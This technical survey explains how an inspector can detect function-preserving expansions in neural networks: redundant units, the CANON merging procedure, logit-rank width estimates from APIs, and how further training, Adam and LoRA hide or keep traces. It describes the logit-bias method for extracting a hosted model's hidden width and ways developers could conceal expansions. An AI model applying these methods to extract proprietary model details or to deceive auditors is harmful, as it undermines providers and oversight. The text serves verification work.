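Fefferman and Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* that, under certain conditions, the output of a tanh network with more layers determines its weights, up to the same changes of order and sign. The conditions rule out twin units, for which only the sum of the outgoing weights matters, and require all constants and connecting weights to be non-zero. An expanded network breaks such conditions by design. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) argues that the conditions also exclude many ordinary networks, and looks for weaker ones. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), this line of work showed that all redundancy in tanh networks comes from changes within single layers.

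ReLU networks have further kinds of redundancy. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that with one hidden layer there is just one more, which comes from the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

This allows six units to cancel although no two of them are twins:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = 0.

The first pair gives x₁, the second gives x₂ and the third subtracts their sum. A developer could add all six units to a layer, and the merging algorithm would find nothing to merge. GELU satisfies the same identity, so the problem also affects GELU networks.

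Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, give a test that catches such cases in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. Each unit bends the function along the line where its sum is zero (a plane or hyperplane if there are more than two inputs). The size of the bend is the norm of the unit's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. The inspector groups units that share a line, whichever side they are active on, and adds up their bends. In the example, the two units on each of the three lines have equal and opposite bends, so the function doesn't bend there. Dereich and Kassing prove that a function that bends along n lines needs n, n + 1 or n + 2 hidden units, so a network with more than n + 2 is reducible.

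Even a ReLU network of minimal size may not have unique weights. Ramakrishnan gives this pair:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two expressions agree everywhere. For example, both give −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0). Each has three units, but reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors can't turn one expression into the other.

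In a network with more than one hidden layer, a unit can be redundant because the earlier layers can produce only certain combinations of outputs. Suppose the first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1), and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(b − a). Because b is never larger than a, this unit always outputs 0. Its weights look ordinary, and it would be active for some inputs if a and b could vary independently. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers, taken alone, has weights that are unique up to reordering and rescaling, but the whole network does not. An inspector who works layer by layer will miss this redundancy, though she may be able to find it by running the model.

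For ReLU and most modern networks, merging units without changing the function therefore proves that a smaller network was enough, but an inspector who finds nothing to merge can't rule out a smaller network.

### Detection, size and weights

Yan and colleagues tried to find the added units in watermarked models they had expanded themselves. They first considered a defender who knows that a model contains added units but not how they were made. This defender joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and looks for unusual lists, either by clustering or with a method based on singular values. Both approaches detected split units less readily than zero units. Split units have weights much like those of the originals, so they stand out only when compared with other units split from the same original.

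A second defender knows the constructions and uses the merging algorithm. Yan and colleagues report that no added units remained after merging, but the watermarks were still unreadable. All nine had rescaled errors of 51.8 to 62.4 per cent, where anything above 50 per cent counts as a lost message. They attribute this to the developer's rescaling of the units, because the merged weights don't show the scale factors. A third defender, who also has the original model, could use it to restore the order and scale of the units.

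These experiments separate three results that people can easily confuse:

| Result | What the inspector needs | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting redundancy | One convincing set of added units or layers | Deciding whether to trust the parameter count |
| Recovering the size | A complete search for redundant parts | Estimating training compute |
| Recovering the weights | The order and scale of the units, and any rotation of the stream | Reading watermarks and comparing individual weights |

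Yan and colleagues achieved the first two but not the third. That would have been enough for an inspector who wants to know the parameter count N in C ≈ 6ND, because the scale factors don't affect it. Comparisons that ignore scale could also still link the reduced model to its original.

The recovered size can also be too large or too small. If the inspector overlooks some added units, her estimate stays too high. If the original model contained useless units of its own, she will remove those too, and the reduced network will be smaller than the one the developer trained. Training those units used computing power, so her compute estimate would be slightly too low. The recovered widths are much more likely to be the original ones if every layer shrinks from 22,016 units to exactly 11,008 than if the layers end up at irregular numbers such as 10,871 and 10,994.

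### Redundancy in ordinary networks

Exactly reducible networks form a set of measure zero, so the chance of getting one by choosing weights at random is zero. Computers round weights, which makes the chance slightly larger than zero, but two units with 4,096 incoming weights each would still have to match in all of them. Farrugia-Roberts warns that training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour simple solutions. Even so, he describes trained networks as approximately compressible, meaning that smaller networks can compute similar but not identical functions.

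Exact zeros have more innocent explanations than exact twins. A ReLU unit that no longer switches on for any training example stops learning from the data, and weight decay, which many developers use to shrink every weight a little at each step, can eventually bring that unit's weights down to zero. Some developers also set weights to zero on purpose to make a model smaller or faster. A few zero units are therefore weak evidence of expansion. Thousands of twin units are much stronger evidence, although a developer could also produce them by starting several units with identical weights or by openly enlarging the model to save money.

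Ordinary networks are approximately compressible, so tests with a loose enough tolerance will show apparent redundancy in any of them. The inspector therefore needs to compare near matches with those in models of similar design whose training history she trusts, counting how many pairs of units pass the same tests at each tolerance. If those models have no pairs with a similarity above 0.99 and the suspect model has 11,008 in every layer, a loose tolerance does not explain the suspect model's matches.

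## Finding and removing added units by running the model

An inspector who can run the model can compare its units' activations, the numbers they output for a particular input, as well as their weights. The activation of one twin unit is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input, however the earlier layers have been changed.

The previous section described two second-layer copies that read the same pair of identical first-layer units, one with weights (5, 1) and the other with weights (2, 4). If the first-layer units each output 2, both copies receive 12, and if they each output 3, both receive 18. The copies therefore have equal activations, and the inspector can match them without first merging the layer below.

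Activations also help with three other cases that are hard to spot in the weights:

- **Units that never switch on.** Their weights can look ordinary, as in the previous section's example, but their activations are 0 for every input.
- **Identity layers built from cancelling pairs.** The residual stream is the same before and after such a layer, apart from rounding. A small change is not enough to identify one, since many ordinary layers change the stream only slightly.
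- **Larger groups that cancel without containing twins.** In the six-unit ReLU group from the previous section, any one unit is a fixed combination of the other five, so a matrix of their activations has rank 5 at most. If the inspector removes one unit and transfers its contribution to the other five, their outgoing weights all become zero.

However, running the model only shows how units behave on the inputs the inspector tries. For example, units that compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) would look like copies if every test input had x₂ = 0. Activations also can't show that a unit's outgoing weights are zero. The inspector should use activations to find candidates, then either check their weights or remove them and check whether the model's outputs change on new inputs.

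### How CANON works

Jiang and colleagues built this kind of search into CANON, a procedure for recovering watermarks from expanded image networks. These networks are convolutional, which means that they apply each unit at every position in an image. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, and adding a unit adds a channel. CANON works as follows:

1. Trace the network to find out which layers read each channel.
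2. Run the network on a fixed set of test images, or probes, and average each channel over the image. The probes can be public or synthetic, so the inspector doesn't need the training data.
3. Write down a 1 for each probe on which the channel's average is above zero and a 0 for the others. This string is the channel's signature.
4. Group the channels that have the same signature.
5. Within each group, estimate the scale between two channels as the median ratio of their averages, and keep the pair only if that ratio fits all the usable probes closely.
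6. For each set of proportional channels, multiply their outgoing weights by their scales and add up the results. If the sum is close to zero in every layer that reads them, delete the whole set. Otherwise, keep one channel and give it the summed weights.
7. Rewrite every layer that reads the affected channels.

The signatures save time by reducing the number of pairs that need a closer comparison. A layer with 512 channels has about 131,000 pairs, but only about 7,900 need a closer comparison if the signatures divide the channels into 16 equal groups. Using the median prevents a few unusual ratios from distorting the estimated scale.

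Averaging over the image discards position, which can make different channels look alike. Two filters that detect the same pen stroke one pixel apart would have almost the same average, although neither is a copy of the other. CANON therefore also checks that the channels' incoming weights are proportional. This check doesn't bring back the problem with copies in earlier layers, because CANON works from the input towards the output, like the merging algorithm in the previous section.

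### An example with three channels

Suppose a layer in an expanded network has three channels, A, B and C, and two later layers, P and Q, read all three. The table gives their averages on four probes and their outgoing weights:

| Channel | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Probe 4 | Signature | Weight in P | Weight in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1011 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1011 | 4 | −6 |
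| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1011 | 5 | 1 |

All three channels have the same signature, so they form one group. B is half of A on probes 1, 3 and 4. Probe 2 gives no ratio because A and B are both 0. The ratio of C to A is 1.5, 0.25 and 0.33 on the same three probes, so C is not a copy of A.

CANON then combines the weights of A and B. In P, the sum is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. In Q, it is 3 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. An inspector who looked only at Q would delete both A and B as a cancelling pair, which would change the input to P. CANON keeps A because it requires the sum to be close to zero in both layers before deleting anything.

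In matrix form, the three old channels are M times the two that remain, with

M = [ 1 0 ; ½ 0 ; 0 1 ].

Multiplying the old weights by M gives new weights of (4, 5) for P and (0, 1) for Q. On probe 1, P received 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 23 from the three channels before, and it now receives 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23 from two. Q still receives 3.

### Where branches join

Many image networks split into branches and later recombine them. When the branches' outputs are added together, their channels must match, so CANON can't remove a channel from only one branch.

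The scales also have to agree across branches. If B is half of A in both branches, it is also half of A in the sum. But if B is half of A in one branch and a third of A in the other, the sum has no fixed ratio. For example, adding (2, 1) and (3, 1) gives (5, 2), while adding (4, 2) and (3, 1) gives (7, 3). CANON therefore uses a single arrangement of channels for all the branches that meet in an addition, and rewrites the layers that take the result as input to match.

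Concatenation places the branches' channels side by side, so CANON can reduce each branch separately. If one branch shrinks from three channels to two and another from four to three, the next layer has five input channels instead of seven.

### Recovering watermarks and widths

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, which mainly join branches by addition, and on InceptionV3 and DenseNet, which rely on concatenation. Each network had learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and carried one of nine watermarks. The researchers added 20 or 50 per cent more channels using splitting, zero units, cancelling groups or one of two mixtures of these. They also reordered and rescaled channels. Neither the expansions nor CANON changed any network's accuracy.

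This produced 360 combinations of network, watermark, type of expansion and amount of expansion. The table shows the percentage of watermark bits read correctly, with the RIGA scheme listed separately because it behaved differently. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent of the bits right.

| Stage | Eight schemes | RIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Before expansion | 99–100% | 91–100% |
| After expansion | 38–64% | 45–62% |
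| After CANON, aligned with the original model | 99–100% | 91–100% |
| After CANON, without the original model | 33–61% | 90–100% |

In every combination, the watermark returned to its original value when the researchers aligned the recovered channels with those of the unexpanded model. Without that model to restore the channels' order and scale, eight of the nine watermarks remained unreadable. Jiang and colleagues' statement that CANON doesn't require the original model therefore applies only to removing the added channels.

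In another test on ResNet-18, the researchers left out the deliberate reordering and rescaling. When the added units were zero units or cancelling groups, seven of the nine schemes recovered at least 93 per cent of the bits without the original model. When the units were added by splitting, only RIGA did. Jiang and colleagues point out that merging can rearrange channels even if nobody has shuffled them on purpose.

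In every run, the alignment paired each recovered channel with one in the original, so CANON had also restored the original widths in the layers the researchers checked. They checked only the layers that carried a watermark, between one and all 21 of ResNet-18's layers, depending on the scheme.

CANON also worked on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories, even when the researchers doubled the number of channels. They ran it on unexpanded versions of all four networks with each of the nine watermarks, and it removed no weights and changed no layer's shape in any of these 36 models. A run typically took around ten seconds, and most took less than a minute.

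These results leave two large gaps. The researchers never trained a network further after expanding it, so the copies they looked for were still exact apart from rounding. They also tested only image networks with small inputs. In its current form, CANON can't process a whole transformer, because attention and LayerNorm are barriers to M.

### Adapting the search to transformers

An inspector could still use the same idea inside a transformer's blocks, for example to find and merge copied hidden units in a feed-forward block. A transformer computes each hidden unit's activation separately for every token, so one text of 4,096 tokens gives 4,096 activations per unit.

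The on/off signatures would need to change for GELU, which outputs small negative numbers where ReLU would output 0, so few units are ever exactly off. The inspector could instead compare the full lists of activations by cosine similarity. In a gated block, she should record the gate's output separately, because copies can share a gate row but have different up-projections. Copied attention heads are easy to recognise because, before the output matrix, they produce the same vector as the original head at each token.

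To detect a widened residual stream, an investigator can record the stream at each block for many tokens and calculate the rank of the matrix of recorded vectors. If a developer has doubled the stream from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions by copying, every vector has the form (x, x), so the matrix has rank at most 4,096. The rank stays this low even if the developer rotates the stream or adds cancelling noise to the weights.

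### Reading the width from the outputs

The original width is also visible in the model's outputs. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token by multiplying its final stream vector by a matrix with one row per token. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) gives the logits 3, 1 and 4, and (2, 5) gives 2, 5 and 7. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so the lists of logits span only two dimensions although each has three entries.

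In general, the logits span at most as many dimensions as the stream. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure width. They sent a model more random prompts than its suspected width, put the logits into a matrix and looked for the largest relative drop between one singular value and the next. The number of singular values before the drop is the estimate:

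| Model | Actual width | Estimated width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

A function-preserving expansion leaves the logits unchanged, so it can't change this estimate. If the developer of the small model doubles its stream, the vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 3, 1) and the output matrix repeats its rows at half size. The logits are still 3, 1 and 4 and still span two dimensions, although the file now gives a width of 4. If someone doubled the stream of LLaMA 7B, the file would give a width of 8,192, but the estimate from the logits would still be 4,096.

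The measured rank can fall slightly short of the stated width even in a model that was never expanded. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but Carlini and colleagues found that about a dozen of them carry signals too weak to detect at normal precision. Larger shortfalls can also occur without expansion. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model with a width of 64 whose logits spanned only 40 dimensions, because its inputs varied in 8 dimensions and its one feed-forward block, with 32 hidden units, could add at most 32 more. A low rank therefore shows that part of the stream is unused, but the inspector needs other evidence to tell why. An estimate of exactly half the stated width would be more suspicious than one that is not a simple fraction of it.

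The outputs also can't reveal added hidden units, attention heads or identity layers. Khilar shows this by adding a cancelling pair of units to the toy model's feed-forward block, widening it from 32 units to 34 without changing the outputs beyond rounding error. In the same model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix can change freely, because they only affect directions the inputs never use.

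Width alone therefore doesn't determine a model's size. At a width of 4,096, for example, 32 layers give about 6.4 billion parameters and 64 layers give 12.9 billion. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) notes that most known language models of this width have around 7 billion parameters, but that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

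### Models behind an API

An inspector who has the weights can calculate every logit herself. If the model runs on the developer's servers, she depends on the developer's API. In early 2024, some APIs returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. For a given prompt, each token's log-probability is its logit minus the same constant, so subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary removes the constant. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the resulting vectors still span no more dimensions than the stream.

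Both teams got values for the remaining tokens by using logit bias, a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. A large enough bias brings a token into the list of top results, and subtracting the bias gives the token's original score relative to the others. With this method, Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. OpenAI confirmed these figures. It also confirmed the researchers' widths for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked them not to publish those.

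Finlayson and colleagues used nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate its width at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the real figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs raise the rank. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. An inspector who relies on an API can therefore overestimate the width. Small random noise in the logits is less of a problem. Khilar added increasingly strong noise to the logits of another toy model with a width of 64 and recovered the correct width every time, though the drop in the singular values became much less distinct.

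A provider can also make a hosted model look wider. Carlini and colleagues suggest this as a defence against people who want to learn a model's secrets. They widened the output layer of GPT-2 Small with dimensions that carried weak random signals, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. This changes the outputs slightly, so it is not a function-preserving expansion. If the signals are new each time, repeating a prompt gives different logits. Variation alone doesn't prove that a provider is disguising the width, though, because Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API already gave several slightly different results for the same query, possibly from running copies of the model on different hardware.

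In 2024, after Carlini and colleagues reported their method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions include removing logit bias or forbidding users to combine it with log-probabilities. Limiting log-probabilities alone makes the method more expensive but does not stop it, because users can still work out the scores by adjusting the bias until a different token comes first. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer providers to leave this access open so that customers can check whether a model has changed.

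An inspector with official powers could instead ask the provider for the hosted model's complete logits. If they match those she calculates from the weight file, the hosted model and the file compute the same function on the prompts she tried. But the logits would also match if the provider had expanded the file and was still running the smaller original, because the two versions differ in speed and memory use but not in outputs.

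## What further training hides

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON only on expanded networks that had no further training. Further training changes the weights an inspector compares, so copied weights can diverge and zeros can become nonzero, though some traces survive any amount of training. How quickly the other traces disappear depends on how the developer built the added parts and on the training algorithm.

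### What a training step does to added units

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the training error rises as that weight rises. Take a unit that contributes v·φ(u·x) to the output, where x is its input, u its incoming weights, v its outgoing weight and φ the activation function. Its gradients are

for v: e·φ(u·x)
for u: e·v·φ′(u·x)·x.

Here e is the rate at which the error rises with the output, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Each training step subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate.

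The gradient for the incoming weights contains the outgoing weight, and this determines whether copies separate. The small network from the first section gives 8 for the input (1, 1), and its first unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2. Suppose the correct answer is 9, the error is half the squared difference, so that e = 8 − 9 = −1, and the learning rate is 0.01. One step then has these effects:

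| First unit before the step | Incoming weights after | Outgoing weights after |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | (3.02, 4.02) | 2.07 |
| Split into copies with 1 and 1 | (3.01, 4.01) for both | 1.07 for both |
| Split into copies with 5 and −3 | (3.05, 4.05) and (2.97, 3.97) | 5.07 and −2.93 |

The equal copies are still equal, so they receive equal gradients at the next step too. More data doesn't separate them, because both copies always process the same examples. The copies with unequal outgoing weights now have incoming weights that point in slightly different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.999995 after this step. That similarity can keep falling as training continues.

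Further training can also hide a cancelling pair, whose two neurons start with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to 0. In an example with outgoing weights of 7 and −7, training moves the incoming weights in opposite directions, to (3.07, 4.07) and (2.93, 3.93), so they no longer match. Both outgoing weights rise by 0.07, so they add up to 0.14 instead of 0.

When a zero unit has ordinary incoming weights u, training changes its outgoing weight v first. At the first step, the gradient for u is zero because v is zero, but the gradient for v is not zero as long as the unit switches on. Once v has changed, u can change too.

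If a ReLU or GELU unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights are all zero, it never learns. The gradient for the outgoing weights is multiplied by the unit's output, which is 0, and the gradient for the incoming weights and constant is multiplied by the outgoing weights, which are also 0. An inspector will therefore still find the unit after trillions of training tokens. If only the incoming weights and constant are zero, a GELU unit can learn, because GELU has a slope of ½ at zero. A ReLU unit usually can't, because common software sets its slope there to 0.

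A gated hidden unit multiplies its activated gate, up-projection and outgoing weight. With GELU or a similar activation, the unit can learn if one of these is zero, but not if two are. LLaMA Pro found this problem with zero scale factors.

### Adam and the symmetry lock

Most developers of language models use Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the first step, a weight therefore moves by about the learning rate whether its gradient is 7 or 0.0007. Outgoing weights that start at zero quickly become nonzero, but a weight whose gradient stays at exactly zero doesn't move, so training doesn't revive dead units.

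Adam also weakens the effect of unequal splitting. If two copies have 70 and 30 per cent of the original outgoing weights, gradient descent initially changes their incoming weights in the ratio 7 to 3. Adam removes this difference in scale, so the incoming weights at first change by the same amount. The copies separate only as equal changes to their outgoing weights move those weights away from the 7 to 3 ratio. Copies whose outgoing weights have opposite signs separate immediately, because Adam rescales a gradient but keeps its sign.

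Exact copies stay identical when trained with Adam if their running averages start out equal. Yu and colleagues call this a symmetry lock and show that it also applies to Muon, a newer algorithm that adjusts the update for a whole matrix so that its directions have similar strength. If the matrix of averaged gradients consists of two identical blocks, the adjusted update does too.

The researchers tested ways to make copied units diverge from the originals in the language model mentioned earlier. They doubled the number of hidden units in each of its expert blocks after 100 billion of its 200 billion training tokens. The model recovered faster and ended with a lower loss when they reset the optimizer's running averages for only the new units than when they copied the averages to the new units or reset them for all units. Resetting only the new units' averages helped because the originals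 and copies then received different updates. Temporarily raising the learning rate for the new weights improved the result further.

A developer who copies units without taking such a step could therefore leave identical units in the model even after long training. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to every copy except the first. They consider the noise unnecessary if training uses dropout, which switches units off at random, so an example can update one copy and not the other. Their identity layers don't need noise either, because the identity matrix already gives each unit a different input.

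Copies sometimes diverge without deliberate noise. Samragh and colleagues observed this in models they had widened with plain copies, and they suggest dropout as a likely cause. Rounding could also make copies diverge, since a chip may add the same numbers in a different order for each copy. An inspector should still run the exact tests on a model that has had further training, but she can't rely on finding exact matches.

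### Copies that train like the original

In the form of splitting that Zhang and colleagues use, described earlier, the copies stay proportional even when they have different sizes. With factors of 0.6 and 0.8 for both incoming and outgoing weights, the first unit of the small network becomes two units:

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit | (3, 4), outgoing 2 | (3.02, 4.02), outgoing 2.07 |
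| Copy with factor 0.6 | (1.8, 2.4), outgoing 1.2 | (1.812, 2.412), outgoing 1.242 |
| Copy with factor 0.8 | (2.4, 3.2), outgoing 1.6 | (2.416, 3.216), outgoing 1.656 |

Each copy is still exactly 0.6 or 0.8 times the original. Scaling u and v by the same factor scales both gradients by that factor, so every later step preserves these proportions. Throughout training, the expanded network therefore gives the same outputs as the original would if trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues prove this for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but the algebra also works for ordinary steps.

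Their main theorem concerns where training ends up for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms is homogeneous, because doubling all its weights quadruples its output.

Suppose such a network sorts examples into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The margin of an example is its label times the network's output, so it is positive if the answer is correct. One can look for the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Any solution must normally satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which here require the weight vector to be a sum of the margins' gradients, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Only examples whose margin is exactly 1 can contribute to this sum.

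Earlier research found that training homogeneous classifiers often moves the weights towards a direction that satisfies the KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues prove that their splitting turns any KKT point of the original network into a KKT point of the expanded one. So if the original has already reached such a direction, the expanded network is at a possible end point of training on the same data. The added units don't cause further training to move the weights away from that direction, so the copies still match.

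Copies may still not survive in a real model. The theorem doesn't show that slightly disturbed copies become proportional again. Adam also breaks the proportion between copies scaled by different factors, because it gives the smaller copy updates as large as the bigger one's. Transformers are not homogeneous, but the argument about equal gradients still applies to exact copies of their hidden units. An inspector can conclude only that plain training on familiar data is a poor way to remove copies, and that the developer needs some source of asymmetry to do it.

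### Inserted and repeated layers

In an identity layer with a zero output projection, only the projection learns at the first training step. The gradients for the layer's other weights are zero because the projection multiplies their output by zero. If the developer copied those weights from a neighbouring layer, they match it until the projection has changed, unless the neighbour changes first.

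If an added layer's output projection started at zero, its small weights can reveal the addition even after some further training. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam's first step moves these weights from zero to a magnitude of about 0.0001, while trained weights are often around 0.01 or larger. An inspector can compare the norms of the output projections across all layers and look for a few that are unusually small. Longer training at a higher learning rate can bring those norms into the usual range.

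When layers are repeated, as in SOLAR, training doesn't keep the copies identical. The two copies of a layer sit at different depths, so they receive different inputs and gradients from the first step. But their large weights don't become unrelated immediately, so the inspector can still look for pairs of layers whose corresponding units are more alike than those of other layers.

In a ReLU network without a residual stream, an inserted identity layer starts with singular values of exactly 1. If training adds a change whose largest singular value is 0.2, the layer's singular values all stay between 0.8 and 1.2. If the other layers have a much wider range, an inspector has reason to look more closely at this one.

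### How long a low rank lasts

The same limit applies to other matrices. Let W be a weight matrix before further training and Δ the total change that training makes to it. Weyl's inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, states that each singular value moves by at most the largest singular value of Δ:

|σᵢ(W + Δ) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖Δ‖₂.

Doubling the width of a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 gives 3, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose further training then changes the matrix by Δ. If ‖Δ‖₂ is 0.2, the second value is at least 0.8 and the last two are at most 0.2, so a gap remains. If ‖Δ‖₂ is 0.6, the second value could fall to 0.4 and the third could rise to 0.6, which would close the gap. In general, a gap is certain to remain only while the original matrix's smallest non-zero singular value is more than twice ‖Δ‖₂.

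Real matrices often have some very small singular values, so a clean gap may disappear early. The inspector can instead count how many values are small. Suppose a square matrix of width 4,096 contains random weights with a typical size of 0.02. Its largest singular value is about 2.56. Copying it into a matrix of width 8,192 halves the weights to about 0.01 and adds 4,096 zero singular values. The table shows what happens if further training then adds random changes. The last column is for a random matrix of width 8,192 that nobody expanded, with the same largest singular value:

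| Typical change per weight | ‖Δ‖₂ | Values no larger than ‖Δ‖₂, expanded | Values no larger than ‖Δ‖₂, not expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.018 | at least 4,096 | about 70 |
| 0.001 | 0.18 | at least 4,096 | about 740 |
| 0.005 | 0.91 | at least 4,096 | about 3,600 |

When the changes are a tenth of the weights' size, the expanded matrix still has over five times as many small singular values as the other matrix. At half the weights' size, the counts are too close to tell the two apart. Trained matrices are not random, so an inspector would need to compare the suspect model with similar trained models.

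Changes that affect only a few directions hide much less. If the expanded matrix had rank r, a more general form of Weyl's inequality gives

σᵣ₊ₖ(W + Δ) ≤ σₖ(Δ).

For example, if Δ has only three large singular values, no more than three of the former zeros can become large.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, makes changes of this limited kind. It fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix, training two thin matrices and adding their product to the frozen one. For a matrix of width 8,192, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 262,144 weights instead of 67 million. The product has a rank of at most 16.

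If a developer doubles a model's width from 4,096 to 8,192 by plain copying, each square matrix has rank at most 4,096. A rank-16 LoRA update can raise that to at most 4,112, so at least 4,080 of the matrix's 8,192 singular values are still zero. The developer would need to merge at least 256 such updates into the weights to bring the matrix to full rank.

Saving the merged weights in bfloat16 adds rounding errors, which usually have full rank. With weights of about 0.01, these errors can produce singular values of up to about 0.003. The inspector therefore needs the numerical rank, which counts only singular values above a chosen threshold, and that threshold must be higher than the rounding errors can reach.

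LoRA also limits how many directions the residual stream can gain. In a model with 32 layers, 64 matrices write to the stream, one from each attention block and one from each feed-forward block. If LoRA applies a rank-16 update to each matrix and leaves the token table unchanged, the stream can gain at most 64 × 16 = 1,024 directions, so it would span no more than 5,120 of its 8,192 dimensions. This assumes that the blocks have no added constants.

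If the developer copied the output matrix without adding cancelling noise and didn't train it afterwards, its rank is still at most 4,096. The logits then span at most 4,096 dimensions, even if full fine-tuning has changed every other matrix in the model. An inspector could use the logit method of Carlini and colleagues to find the original width without seeing the weights.

### What experiments on growing models found

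Full training on a large dataset can remove the spectral trace. Samragh and colleagues measured how their copied weights changed, using matrices in which each row started as two identical halves. The cosine similarity between the halves was 1 in every layer at the start and fell in most layers during training.

They also compared singular values before and after training a widened model on about 250 billion tokens. The model had the OLMo architecture, and they had widened it from about 1 billion parameters to 2.9 billion. Before this training, half the singular values in the matrices they examined were zero. Afterwards, the rank of those matrices was about as high as in a model that had started from random weights. An inspector who looked only for missing rank would therefore have found little evidence of the expansion.

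These experiments tested whether the larger model used its extra capacity, so they don't show what share of expansions an inspector would detect after a given number of tokens of further training. The similarity results also vary between layers, so testing a single matrix could mislead an inspector.

Training on this scale is expensive, but it doesn't make the inspector's compute estimate accurate. Take the earlier example of a model with 7 billion parameters that its developer trains on 2 trillion tokens and then expands to 14 billion. Training the larger model on 250 billion more tokens would raise the true compute by a quarter, to 1.05 × 10²³ operations. An inspector who assumed the model had 14 billion parameters throughout would estimate 1.89 × 10²³, or 1.8 times the true figure. If 250 billion tokens removed the traces from this model too, the developer could hide the expansion and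 still exaggerate the compute used in the original training run.

Mallik and colleagues found that some traces of copying can remain after further training. They measured effective rank, which counts the directions in a matrix, weighting each by how strongly the matrix uses it. Models grown with Net2Net had a lower effective rank than models grown with the researchers' own method. That method pads with zeros, so it leaves no copied units for an inspector to match.

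In a comparison of models enlarged by different factors, those that had gained more parameters were more like models trained from scratch after further training, on several measures of internal structure. The suggested explanation is that the original makes up a smaller share of a larger network, so it has less influence. After extensive training, an inspector may therefore find a large expansion harder to detect than a small one, even though the large one distorts the parameter count more.

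### When the developer freezes part of the model

Limited fine-tuning can leave exact traces in the weights that the developer doesn't train. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, wanted to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. They duplicated the hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. They then fine-tuned it in two ways:

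| Version | Weights they trained | What remains exact |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Incoming and outgoing weights of the new copies | All weights of the original units, with their outgoing weights halved |
| Alternative for harder tasks | Incoming weights of both copies | Outgoing weights, which still match in pairs |

In the default version, an inspector who has Gemma 3 1B can find every original unit unchanged apart from the factor of ½. Without that model, she can only compare each original unit with a copy that further training has changed. In the alternative version, she doesn't need the original model, because the paired outgoing weights match exactly. The gradient formulas also imply that the two copies' incoming weights will stay equal unless dropout, rounding or different optimiser averages make them differ.

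Adila and colleagues found that expanding only nine or ten layers worked about as well as expanding all of them. They chose the layers whose weights had changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. An inspector should therefore test each layer separately, because an average over the whole model could hide an expansion of only some layers.

They also examined how ordinary fine-tuning changes the incoming matrices of the feed-forward blocks. The changes with the highest effective rank were in the early layers when the model was trained to judge whether one scientific statement follows from another, in the middle and late layers for translation, and in nearly all layers for mathematics. Even the highest ranks were only a fraction of full rank. If fine-tuning an expanded model has similar effects, the inspector's best chance of detecting the expansion is in the layers that the task changed least.

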